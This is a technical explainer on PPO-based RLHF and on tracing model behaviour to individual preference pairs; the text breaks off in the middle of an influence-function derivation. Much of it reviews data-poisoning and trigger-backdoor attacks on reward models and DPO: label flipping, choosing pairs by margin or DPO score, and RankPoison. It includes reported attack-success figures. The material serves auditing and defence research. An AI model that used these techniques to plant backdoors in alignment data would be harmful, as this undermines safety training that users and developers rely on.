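# Finding influential training examples in PPO-based RLHF when reward scores do not reveal them

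## How preference pairs shape a model trained with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can write down, such as using a helpful tone or refusing without lecturing. In the classic version, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

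Someone auditing a model trained with PPO-based RLHF may find odd behavior, such as the model no longer refusing requests when a certain word appears, and may want to know which of tens of thousands of human comparisons caused it. This is hard to determine because the comparisons train a separate reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. Ranking the comparisons by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses has done little better than choosing them at random.

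### From a comparison to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. For example, the prompt might ask whether antibiotics help with a cold. One response explains that colds are viral and antibiotics do nothing for them, and the other recommends finishing some leftover pills. If an annotator picks the first response, it is recorded as $y_c$ and the second as $y_r$.

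Before developers can use a preference pair, they need a model that answers questions, since a freshly pretrained model merely continues text. They get one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict demonstrations of good answers one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the comparisons.

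The pair then goes into training the reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that the annotator prefers $y_c$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

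The difference $m$ is the reward margin. Training minimises the negative log of this probability, averaged over the dataset $D$ of preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

If the antibiotics pair currently gets scores of 1.2 and 0.4, its margin is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla_\phi m$, so the gradient of the margin is scaled by $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.31 here. This factor would be 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has little effect on the weights at that moment, unless the gradient of the margin is very large.

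The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score does not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The pairs are also not independent, because the InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element.

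Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, that the most common practice is to train reward models for one pass over the data. After that pass, the annotator's opinion about antibiotics remains only as a small change in the reward model's parameters $\phi$.

### Rollouts and the PPO loss

PPO works in rounds. At the start of a round the policy, meaning the language model in training, generates responses to a batch of prompts. No human reads them. The reward model scores each one, and the training code subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

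$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the policy can learn to produce poor text that gets high scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a $\beta$ of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for its larger reward models.

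Suppose the antibiotics prompt turns up in this stage, the policy's new response scores 0.9, and the log ratio is 2. With $\beta$ at 0.05 the total is 0.8. Whether 0.8 is good depends on what the policy usually earns from such a prompt, so PPO trains yet another network, the value model $V_\psi$, to predict the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Both Ouyang and colleagues and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* started the value model from the reward model's weights. The gap between outcome and prediction is the advantage. PPO computes it backwards from the last token:

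$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\psi(s_{t+1}) - V_\psi(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

In these formulas, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. The token-level reward $r_t$ includes that token's share of the KL penalty and, at the final token, the reward model's score. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but Lambert notes that RLHF normally sets it to 1. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between bias and variance. When $\lambda$ is also 1, the recursion simplifies to $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V_\psi(s_t)$, where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from position $t$ onwards. If the value model predicted 0.5 at the start of the antibiotics response, the first token has an advantage of 0.3, and training makes that token more likely.

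How much more likely is the business of the clipped loss, written here for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clip}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\!\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The old policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, generated this round's responses, so the ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and moves away from it as the optimizer takes steps on the same batch (one to four, according to Lambert). The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Schulman and colleagues suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$. The gradient vanishes only when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\epsilon$, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise, PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient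 step. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 gave an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

These formulas compare the policy with two models that are easily confused. Clipping uses the old policy, which changes every round, so it limits how fast the policy moves, while the KL penalty uses the fixed reference model and limits how far the policy moves in total. The full PPO loss also contains a squared-error term for the value model and often an entropy bonus that keeps the responses varied. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also added gradients from ordinary pretraining text to repair drops in performance on public benchmarks.

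The PPO loss contains neither $y_c$ nor $y_r$. The antibiotics pair affects the loss indirectly, by changing the reward model's parameters $\phi$, which determine the rewards used to compute the advantage. The pair's effect is therefore weak but very wide, because a small change in $\phi$ alters the score of every response in every round, including responses to prompts unrelated to medicine. If the value model is initialized from the reward model's weights, the pair also affects PPO through the value model, but this effect still comes from the reward model.

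### Pairs, prompts and rollouts

The pair can affect PPO in one other way, through its prompt. Some developers, but not all, reuse the prompts from their preference data in the reinforcement learning stage, which is one reason to distinguish three kinds of training example.

| Training example | Contents | Origin | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | A prompt, a chosen and a rejected response | Annotators comparing responses | The reward model's loss |
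| PPO prompt | A prompt with no response and no label | User requests, or the preference data | The start of a rollout |
| Rollout | A prompt and a generated response, with reward, values and advantages | The current policy, afresh in each round | The PPO loss |

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues built a separate set of 31,000 PPO prompts, without human labels, from requests to OpenAI's API. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) instead assume that the same prompts are used for reward model training and PPO, following a pipeline that Anthropic researchers described in 2022. In that case, the antibiotics prompt appears again in PPO with a new response, which is judged by the reward model instead of the annotator.

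A preference pair usually affects the policy only through the reward model and the pair's prompt, but Rando and Tramèr also used the chosen responses as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The policy was therefore trained on those responses before any reward model existed. They did this for simplicity and report that their attack doesn't need it. An auditor still has to check for such reuse, because it lets the preference data influence the policy directly.

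The literature on tracing a model's behaviour to its data uses the word "sample" for several of these objects. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores whole rollouts, while *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores a single occurrence of a sample in one small batch of PPO training. Both score data from the reinforcement learning stage, not preference pairs. This difference matters in practice because deleting a harmful rollout leaves the reward model unchanged, and the next round may well produce a similar rollout with a similarly high reward.

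### PPO beside DPO and GRPO

PPO with a learned reward model is one of several methods now in use. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or rollouts, using a loss much like the reward model's. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it a standard alternative for open-weight models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the rollouts but drops the value model. It generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that PPO needs a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference model, while GRPO with rule-based rewards needs only the policy and the reference model.

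Recent textbooks associate PPO and GRPO with different tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPO with a KL penalty under the alignment of language models and GRPO under reasoning, where a program can often check the answer, so no reward has to be learned from human choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also calls GRPO the dominant choice for reasoning models. Researchers still use PPO for preference-like goals, as Liu and colleagues did in an RLHF-style test of reducing toxic output. It is harder to establish how many current commercial models depend on PPO. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes it as the workhorse behind GPT-4 and Claude but cites no source, and Lambert remarks that large companies often keep such work hidden. The question of which preference pairs matter extends beyond PPO, because GRPO can also use a learned reward model, and the pairs then affect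 the policy's loss just as indirectly.

### Influence and poisoning

To call a pair influential is to make a claim about a training run that didn't happen. Let $\hat\theta(D)$ be the policy that results from training a reward model on the dataset $D$ and then running PPO against it, and let $f$ be the target function, some number that measures the behaviour in question. The leave-one-out effect of a pair $z_i$ is the change in $f$ when the developers remove that pair and repeat the training:

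$$\mathrm{LOO}_i(f) = f\big(\hat\theta(D \setminus \{z_i\})\big) - f\big(\hat\theta(D)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues define the same quantity for PPO samples, adapting an idea that Koh and Liang applied to supervised learning in 2017. If $f$ measures harmfulness, a negative value means that removing the pair makes the model less harmful. Shu and colleagues use a different sign convention, in which a positive influence score marks an example that improves performance on a validation set. An auditor who mixes the two conventions will remove the wrong data.

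The influence of a preference pair is defined only relative to a target function $f$. Rando and Tramèr's main measure of a policy can serve as $f$. They had the policy respond to 224 test prompts and scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data. With a different $f$, such as response length, the most influential pairs could be quite different.

Researchers estimate a preference pair's influence because computing it exactly is infeasible for a real dataset. The harmlessness portion of Anthropic's public preference data, which several attack studies use, contains 42,537 pairs, so exact leave-one-out effects would require training that many reward models and doing at least that many PPO runs. Even more runs would be needed because PPO samples its rollouts at random, so two runs on identical data differ, and an effect smaller than this variation only shows up in an average over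 many runs. Redundancy adds to the difficulty. When a pair comes from a ranking of nine responses, removing it leaves 35 other pairs from that ranking in the data, and they probably imply most of the same information.

A poisoned pair is one that someone has altered to change the trained model's behaviour. The simplest alteration is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and the rejected response. A backdoor attack combines the flip with a trigger, a string in the prompt that is meant to switch on the planted behaviour later. If the attack on the reward model works, the model scores a safe response above a harmful one for an ordinary prompt, but below it when the trigger is present. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attack on models trained with DPO and found flipping without a trigger much less effective.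 That makes sense, since flipped labels on ordinary prompts have to outweigh all the unaltered labels that contradict them, while a trigger appears in no unaltered data. With PPO, a backdoor attack also needs some of the PPO prompts to contain the trigger, because otherwise the policy can't learn to respond to it. This is why the reuse of prompts matters so much to Rando and Tramèr's attack.

A poisoned pair can have almost no influence on the policy. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the harmlessness data, about 212 pairs, the share of triggered test pairs that their 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked correctly fell from 73.3% to 42.5%. The policy trained against such a reward model stayed safe, and the backdoor only emerged in the policy when around 5% of the data was poisoned. So the same 212 pairs had a strong joint influence on one target function, the reward model's accuracy,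 and no visible influence on another, the harmfulness of the policy. Even at 5%, the leave-one-out effect of any single poisoned pair is probably close to zero, because some 2,100 similar pairs remain in the data.

Pairs with honest labels can also be influential. Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which pairs to poison by training a DPO policy on clean data and using it to rank the pairs, so the top-ranked pairs were all unpoisoned when they were ranked. An honestly labeled pair may have unusual influence because it is the only one in the dataset on its subject. A label that looks wrong may also reflect a difference of opinion. The annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

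## Why reward margins pick out influential pairs in DPO but not in PPO

Once a developer has trained a reward model, scoring every preference pair by reward margin takes little compute. If the pairs with the largest margins were also the most influential, an auditor could find influential pairs by sorting the dataset by margin. Researchers have tested this idea with poisoning attacks, since an attacker who can alter only a few pairs wants to alter the most influential ones. In DPO, choosing pairs by margin cut the amount of poisoned data needed to about a quarter, and on one measure to about an eighth. For a reward model intended for PPO, a similar ranking made no consistent difference.

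### The oracle test

Rando and Tramèr ran their backdoor attack on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, normally picking the pairs at random. They also simulated an "oracle" attacker, who alters only the pairs with the largest margins according to a 7B reward model trained on clean data, and a narrow attacker, who alters only conversations about murder. They trained a reward model on each altered dataset and tested it on about 2,200 pairs with the trigger in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

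| Share poisoned | Random, 7B | Oracle, 7B | Murder only, 7B | Random, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 26.9 | not reported | 28.4 |

Rando and Tramèr conclude that the oracle attack is very close to random poisoning. That is fair overall, but the individual results vary widely. The oracle did 6.6 points worse than random choice at 0.5% poisoning and 9.2 points better at 3%. Sampling error is only about one point with 2,200 test pairs, so it doesn't explain these gaps. Differences between training runs might, but the table has only one figure per setting. The random 7B result at 3% looks like the outlier, because random poisoning at the same rate brought the 13B model down to 29.5%.

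The higher poisoning rates reveal little about selection. These reward models rank about 74% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so a model that reversed all its rankings when it saw the trigger would still rank about 26% correctly. From 4% upwards, random poisoning already gets within five points of that 26%, so no other choice of pairs could do much better. At the three informative rates, the oracle did worse than random choice at 0.5%, slightly worse at 1% and better at 3%.

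Accuracy also doesn't measure how confidently a reward model gets a pair wrong. Rando and Tramèr compared each test pair's margin with and without the trigger. In a clean reward model, the two margins rise and fall together. As the share of poisoned data grows, the relationship turns negative, and the pairs the model ranks most confidently without the trigger become the ones it reverses most confidently with it. PPO maximises scores, so the size of these reversed margins could affect the policy even after accuracy has stopped falling. An oracle attack might produce larger reversals than a random one at the same accuracy, but the paper doesn't compare them.

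The effect after PPO is even less clear. Rando and Tramèr tried four variations on the 7B pipeline with 3% of the data poisoned, a rate too low for the ordinary random attack to reach the policy. Adding helpfulness data made no difference. A second epoch of PPO made the attack work, though less well than poisoning 5% of the data for one epoch. Restricting the poison to murder produced a backdoor that worked on prompts about murder and had limited effect elsewhere. The fourth variation was oracle poisoning. A figure shows its rewards, but the discussion of the figure gives no result for it, and the description does not make clear whether the most harmful conversations were picked from the whole dataset or only from those about murder. The claim that margins fail to find influential pairs "in PPO" therefore rests mainly on the accuracy of reward models that had not yet been used to train a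 policy.

The reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict whether PPO will produce a backdoor. At 3% poisoning, the oracle and murder-only reward models had similar accuracies, 29.0% and 30.2%, and the murder-only attack produced a working backdoor within its topic. But random poisoning at 4% gave a reward model with 30.4% accuracy, and the policy trained against it stayed safe. This may be partly because the number of triggered prompts also matters. Rando and Tramèr point out that each additional poisoned pair also adds a triggered prompt to PPO, which gives the policy more chances to generate a harmful response and earn a high reward for it. Choosing pairs by margin does not change the number of triggered prompts.

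### Selection by DPO score

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same dataset and the same kind of backdoor, but trained the policies with DPO, which treats the policy's own change in probability as an implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \hat m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

The DPO score $\hat m$ is large when training has made the chosen response much more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers ranked the pairs by this score using a policy trained on clean data, then altered the top-ranked pairs and trained a new policy on the resulting dataset. A replication should follow this written procedure, because the paper's gradient formula gives the name "DPO-Score" to the factor $\sigma(-\hat m)$, which is largest for the pairs with the smallest margins. Ranking by that factor would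 reverse the order.

They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters on 200 prompts. Their main poison score is the difference, according to a clean reward model, between the policy's responses with and without the trigger, and a higher score means a stronger backdoor. These are the scores after five passes over the data:

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% by DPO score | 1% random | 1% by DPO score | 4% random | 5% random |
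|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma | −0.12 | 2.49 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

The paper's main claim is that poisoning 0.5% of the data, chosen by DPO score, is as effective as poisoning 4 to 5% chosen at random. The best support comes from GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the Llama 2 responses were on a scale of 1 to 5, which averaged 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. On the clean reward model's measure, however, the selected 0.5% has less effect than the random 4% for all three models, and less than half the effect for Gemma. A selected 1% roughly matches a random 4% for Llama 2 and Gemma and clearly beats it for Mistral. So a fourfold reduction in poisoned data holds across the models, while an eightfold reduction depends on the model and the measure.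 At 0.1%, or about 42 pairs, selection brought no reliable gain for the two models with reported results.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried choosing pairs by their gradients. They computed each pair's gradient on the policy trained on clean data, averaged the gradients, and ranked each pair by how far its gradient extended in the average direction. This beat random choice but not the DPO score. Using it to filter a larger set of pairs with high DPO scores weakened the attack at low poisoning rates. On Mistral, the poison score at 1% dropped from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the selected pairs evenly over different kinds of prompt didn't help.

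The pairs with the highest DPO scores differed widely across the three models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. Two random selections of that size would share about 0.5%, so the overlap between Mistral and Gemma is far above chance, but most of their top pairs still differ. If the DPO score mainly reflected how much worse one response is than the other, the lists should be more alike. The score must also depend heavily on the model that computes it, so a list of influential pairs from one model is a poor starting point for auditing another.

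Choosing which pairs to flip mattered less without a trigger. Flipping the labels of 25% of the pairs, chosen by DPO score, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

### Whether two-stage training explains the difference

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of learning make it robust against this kind of efficient attack. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at the AI conference AAAI, repeats the suggestion.

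The second stage, PPO, can't be the only reason that choosing pairs by margin helps so little. Reward model training is a single stage of supervised learning with nearly the same loss as DPO. If having only one stage were enough to make margin selection work, the oracle should have beaten random choice at 0.5% and 1% before PPO began, but it did worse. PPO does weaken some poison, since random poisoning at 0.5% doesn't reach the policy, and it might also erase an advantage that survives the first stage.

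Results under random poisoning also suggest that PPO is not generally immune to poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained models with both methods on data with 10% random poison, using two epochs for DPO and one each for PPO's reward model and policy, and the resulting models were similarly harmful. The researchers also note that both methods become vulnerable at around 4 to 5% poison, but the PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, so the only matched comparison is at 10%. The conference version omits the earlier remark that PPO and DPO are alike under random poisoning.

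*Backdoors in RLVR* reports that less than 2% poisoned data can also plant a backdoor in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checking rule supplies the reward. The attack gives large positive rewards to harmful responses and negative rewards to refusals, a far stronger signal than a learned reward model would normally provide. The result doesn't show that 2% would be enough in PPO with a learned reward model, but it suggests that any protection comes from the weak signal the policy receives and not from reinforcement learning itself.

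### What flipping a label does to the gradient

Neither the oracle study nor the DPO study works out what a flipped label does to training. The algebra is short, and it shows why a large margin promises more than it delivers. For an unaltered pair with margin $m$, the reward model's loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the margin, so the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(-m)$. The difference is

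$$-\log \sigma(-m) + \log \sigma(m) = \log \frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = m$$

because $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$. Flipping a pair with a margin of 4 therefore raises its loss by exactly 4, and flipping one with a margin of 0.2 raises it by 0.2. Seen this way, the pair with the larger margin looks twenty times as damaging.

Training follows the gradient, though, and there the margin cancels. Before the flip the pair contributes a gradient of $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla_\phi m$, and afterwards it contributes $\sigma(m)\nabla_\phi m$. The change is

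$$\sigma(m)\,\nabla_\phi m + \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\nabla_\phi m = \nabla_\phi m$$

whatever the value of $m$. The antibiotics pair from earlier, with its margin of 0.8, goes from a weight of −0.31 to one of 0.69. A pair with a margin of 4 goes from −0.02 to 0.98. Both changes come to 1. The confidently ranked pair was contributing almost nothing before the flip and contributes almost the maximum afterwards, while the less certain pair changes from a moderate push in one direction to a moderate push in the other.

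A backdoor attack also changes the prompt. The altered pair's gradient is $\sigma(m_t)\nabla_\phi m_t$, where $m_t$ is the margin for the triggered prompt. The trigger has little effect on a reward model that has never seen it, so $m_t$ starts out close to $m$. The weight $\sigma(m_t)$ is then 0.55 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.98 for a margin of 4. This is less than a twofold increase, and most of it occurs by a margin of 2, where the weight is 0.88.

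Pairs that the clean reward model ranks wrongly have lower weights, such as 0.27 at a margin of −1. A random selection will include some of these pairs. Some of them will have been mislabeled originally, so flipping their labels teaches the reward model to prefer the *safer* response after the trigger. Avoiding such pairs should give the oracle a modest advantage, but it seems unlikely to give an advantage of four or eight times.

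Even these weights overstate the effect the clean margin can have, because the attacker doesn't continue training the clean model. The poisoned reward model starts again from the supervised fine-tuned model with a new output layer, which hasn't yet learned which responses people prefer. In DPO, if the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is exactly zero, so every DPO score is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's score under a different, fully trained model can't affect these first steps. If high-scoring pairs have more influence, it must be mostly because of $\nabla m$, meaning how strongly and in which direction the pair pushes the model's parameters, and how many other pairs push them the same way.

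### Where the gain in DPO may come from

The same algebra applies to DPO, with $\hat m$ replacing $m$ and $\theta$ replacing $\phi$, so a larger weight on high-scoring pairs can't account for most of the gain in DPO. There are several other possible explanations, but the published experiments don't isolate any of them.

The simplest explanation is that the two studies measured different things. The oracle test measured how often a reward model ranked two existing responses correctly, while the DPO experiments measured the harmfulness of new text from the policy. A ranking flips as soon as the margin passes zero, so a small change can reverse it, and random poisoning at 0.5% was already enough to reverse many rankings. Getting a policy to write harmful text takes a larger change. In DPO, random poisoning at 0.5% had almost no effect on harmfulness, so selecting which pairs to poison could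 make a much bigger difference. If the randomly poisoned DPO policies were used to rank triggered test pairs by implicit reward, those rankings might be inverted too, and the contrast between the methods would shrink. The difference in measures seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap, and it would be easy to check.

A high DPO score may also identify pairs with unusually effective gradients. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, a policy that starts with every score at zero ends up with a score for pair $i$ of approximately

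$$\hat m_i \approx \eta \sum_t \nabla \hat m_i(\theta_t) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(1-\sigma(\hat m_j(\theta_t))\big)\,\nabla \hat m_j(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of pairs and $\theta_t$ the policy's weights at step $t$. The pair's final score adds up, over the whole run, how well its gradient lined up with what the rest of the dataset was teaching. Reversing such a pair would push against many others at once. On this reading it makes sense that gradient projection came second. It takes one snapshot at the end of clean training, when the pairs that the policy has already learned contribute little to the average gradient.

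That account applies almost as well to a reward model, so it can explain the oracle's failure only if gradients vary more in DPO. They may well vary more, because the log probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens and its gradient can therefore grow with length, whereas a reward model computes a single score at the final token. The pairs with the top DPO scores might then be mostly those with long or unusual responses that change the policy a lot. Comparing the lengths of the selected and unselected responses would be an easy first test.

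DPO and PPO also use the text of a pair differently. Training on a flipped pair with DPO directly raises the probability of the harmful response relative to the safe one after the trigger, so a clear and complete harmful response gives the policy a clear example to imitate. In PPO, the policy has to produce its own harmful response before the reward model can reward it, and the wording of the poisoned pair has only an indirect effect. This part of the two-stage explanation is still consistent with the oracle test because it concerns the policy, not the reward model's accuracy. The contrast is somewhat weaker in Rando and Tramèr's pipeline, because they also used the poisoned pairs' chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning.

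Repeated training accounts for some of the gain in at least one model. After two passes at 0.5%, selection by DPO score did no better than random choice on Mistral (0.29 against 0.35), but after three it did much better (1.36 against 0.13). On Gemma, it already did much better after two passes (2.65 against 0.23), so a third pass isn't always necessary.

A crossed experiment would separate many of these possibilities. Researchers could select one set of pairs by reward margin and another by DPO score, poison both a DPO run and a full PPO pipeline with each set, and judge all four policies by how harmful their responses are. If the pairs with high DPO scores also worked well in PPO, the difference would lie in the ranking method. If both sets worked in DPO and neither did in PPO, the second stage would seem responsible after all. Either result would be more informative than comparing a reward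 model's accuracy in one study with a policy's responses in another.

### RankPoison and selection for a particular behaviour

Choosing pairs carefully can help in PPO. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues wanted to make a policy write longer responses without making it noticeably less safe. Their method, RankPoison, only swaps labels and leaves the prompts unchanged. They used LLaMA-7B and the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preference examples, and ran the full pipeline through PPO.

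RankPoison starts with the pairs whose rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so that swapping the labels favours length. It then uses a clean reward model to keep only pairs with small margins, amounting to 25% of the dataset. For this filter, Wang and colleagues score each pair by the absolute change in loss when its labels are swapped, which equals $|m|$ by the identity above. Among the remaining pairs, they swap the labels of those with the greatest difference in length, until they have altered 5% of the dataset. Their random baseline also swaps 5%, drawn from all the pairs whose rejected response is longer.

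| Training data | Average response length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's response | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the margin filter | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

RankPoison lengthened responses by about 22 tokens, roughly twice as much as random flips did, and caused less harm. It found the effective pairs by their difference in length, the property the attack was trying to change. The reward-margin filter limited the gain, since responses became even longer when the researchers removed it. At a 1% poisoning rate, neither method lengthened responses, and RankPoison needed at least 3% to do so.

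A backdoor version of RankPoison aimed to make the policy write longer responses only to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned policy wrote a longer response than the clean model to 70.2% of these questions, compared with 45.9% under random flips. Some of the effect spread to other prompts, where 54.4% of responses were longer than the clean model's.

The filter results cast some doubt on the idea that large margins don't matter. Without the filter, the reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 69.0% to 65.8% and the share of harmful policy responses rose from 9.9% to 16.7%, as we would expect if flipping large-margin pairs makes the policy less harmless even after PPO. But removing the filter also let in pairs with greater differences in length, and the policy's responses grew to 116 tokens, which leaves more room for harmful content. Wang and colleagues didn't test large margins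 while holding length fixed, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the margins.

Wang and colleagues' results are another reason not to judge the policy's behaviour by the reward model's accuracy. Random flips left the reward model slightly more accurate on safety than RankPoison did (69.9% against 69.0%), but the resulting policy gave more harmful responses. They note that higher accuracy on safety doesn't necessarily mean a safer policy.

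In both cases where selection is known to have helped after PPO, the researchers chose pairs for their connection to a particular behaviour. RankPoison used differences in length to change length, and the murder-only attack used conversations about murder to change responses about murder. A reward margin measures how strongly the reward model prefers one response over the other. It doesn't include a target function, so an auditor gets the same ranking whether the problem is harmfulness, verbosity or anything else.

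A first-order estimate makes the omission plain. If $f$ is a target function measured on the reward model, flipping pair $i$ in one small gradient step over $N$ pairs changes $f$ by about

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\,\nabla_\phi f \cdot \nabla_\phi m_i$$

A pair's influence on a behaviour depends on whether the pair's gradient points along the behaviour's gradient. The margin itself is not a term in this comparison. Influence functions extend the comparison from a single step to a whole training run.

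## Measuring a preference pair's influence on the reward model

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less in the loss. It comes from robust statistics in the 1970s.

### From the training loss to an influence score

Let $\ell_i = -\log\sigma(m_i)$ be the loss of pair $z_i$, and suppose training has found the weights $\hat\phi$ that minimise the average loss over all $N$ pairs. Giving $z_i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum:

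$$\hat\phi(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\phi\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\phi) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\phi)$$

At a minimum the gradient of this objective is zero, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\phi}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\phi \ell_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell_i$$

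where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, a target function $f$ then changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) = -\nabla_\phi f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell_i$$

This is the pair's influence score. Removing the pair corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the leave-one-out effect is roughly $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)/N$.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this formula to reward models. Their target function is the total loss on a validation set, a small collection of preference pairs whose labels the auditor trusts. With the Bradley-Terry gradients written out, the score becomes

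$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{val}}(z_i) = -\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{val}} \big(1-\sigma(m_j)\big)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\nabla_\phi m_j^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi m_i$$

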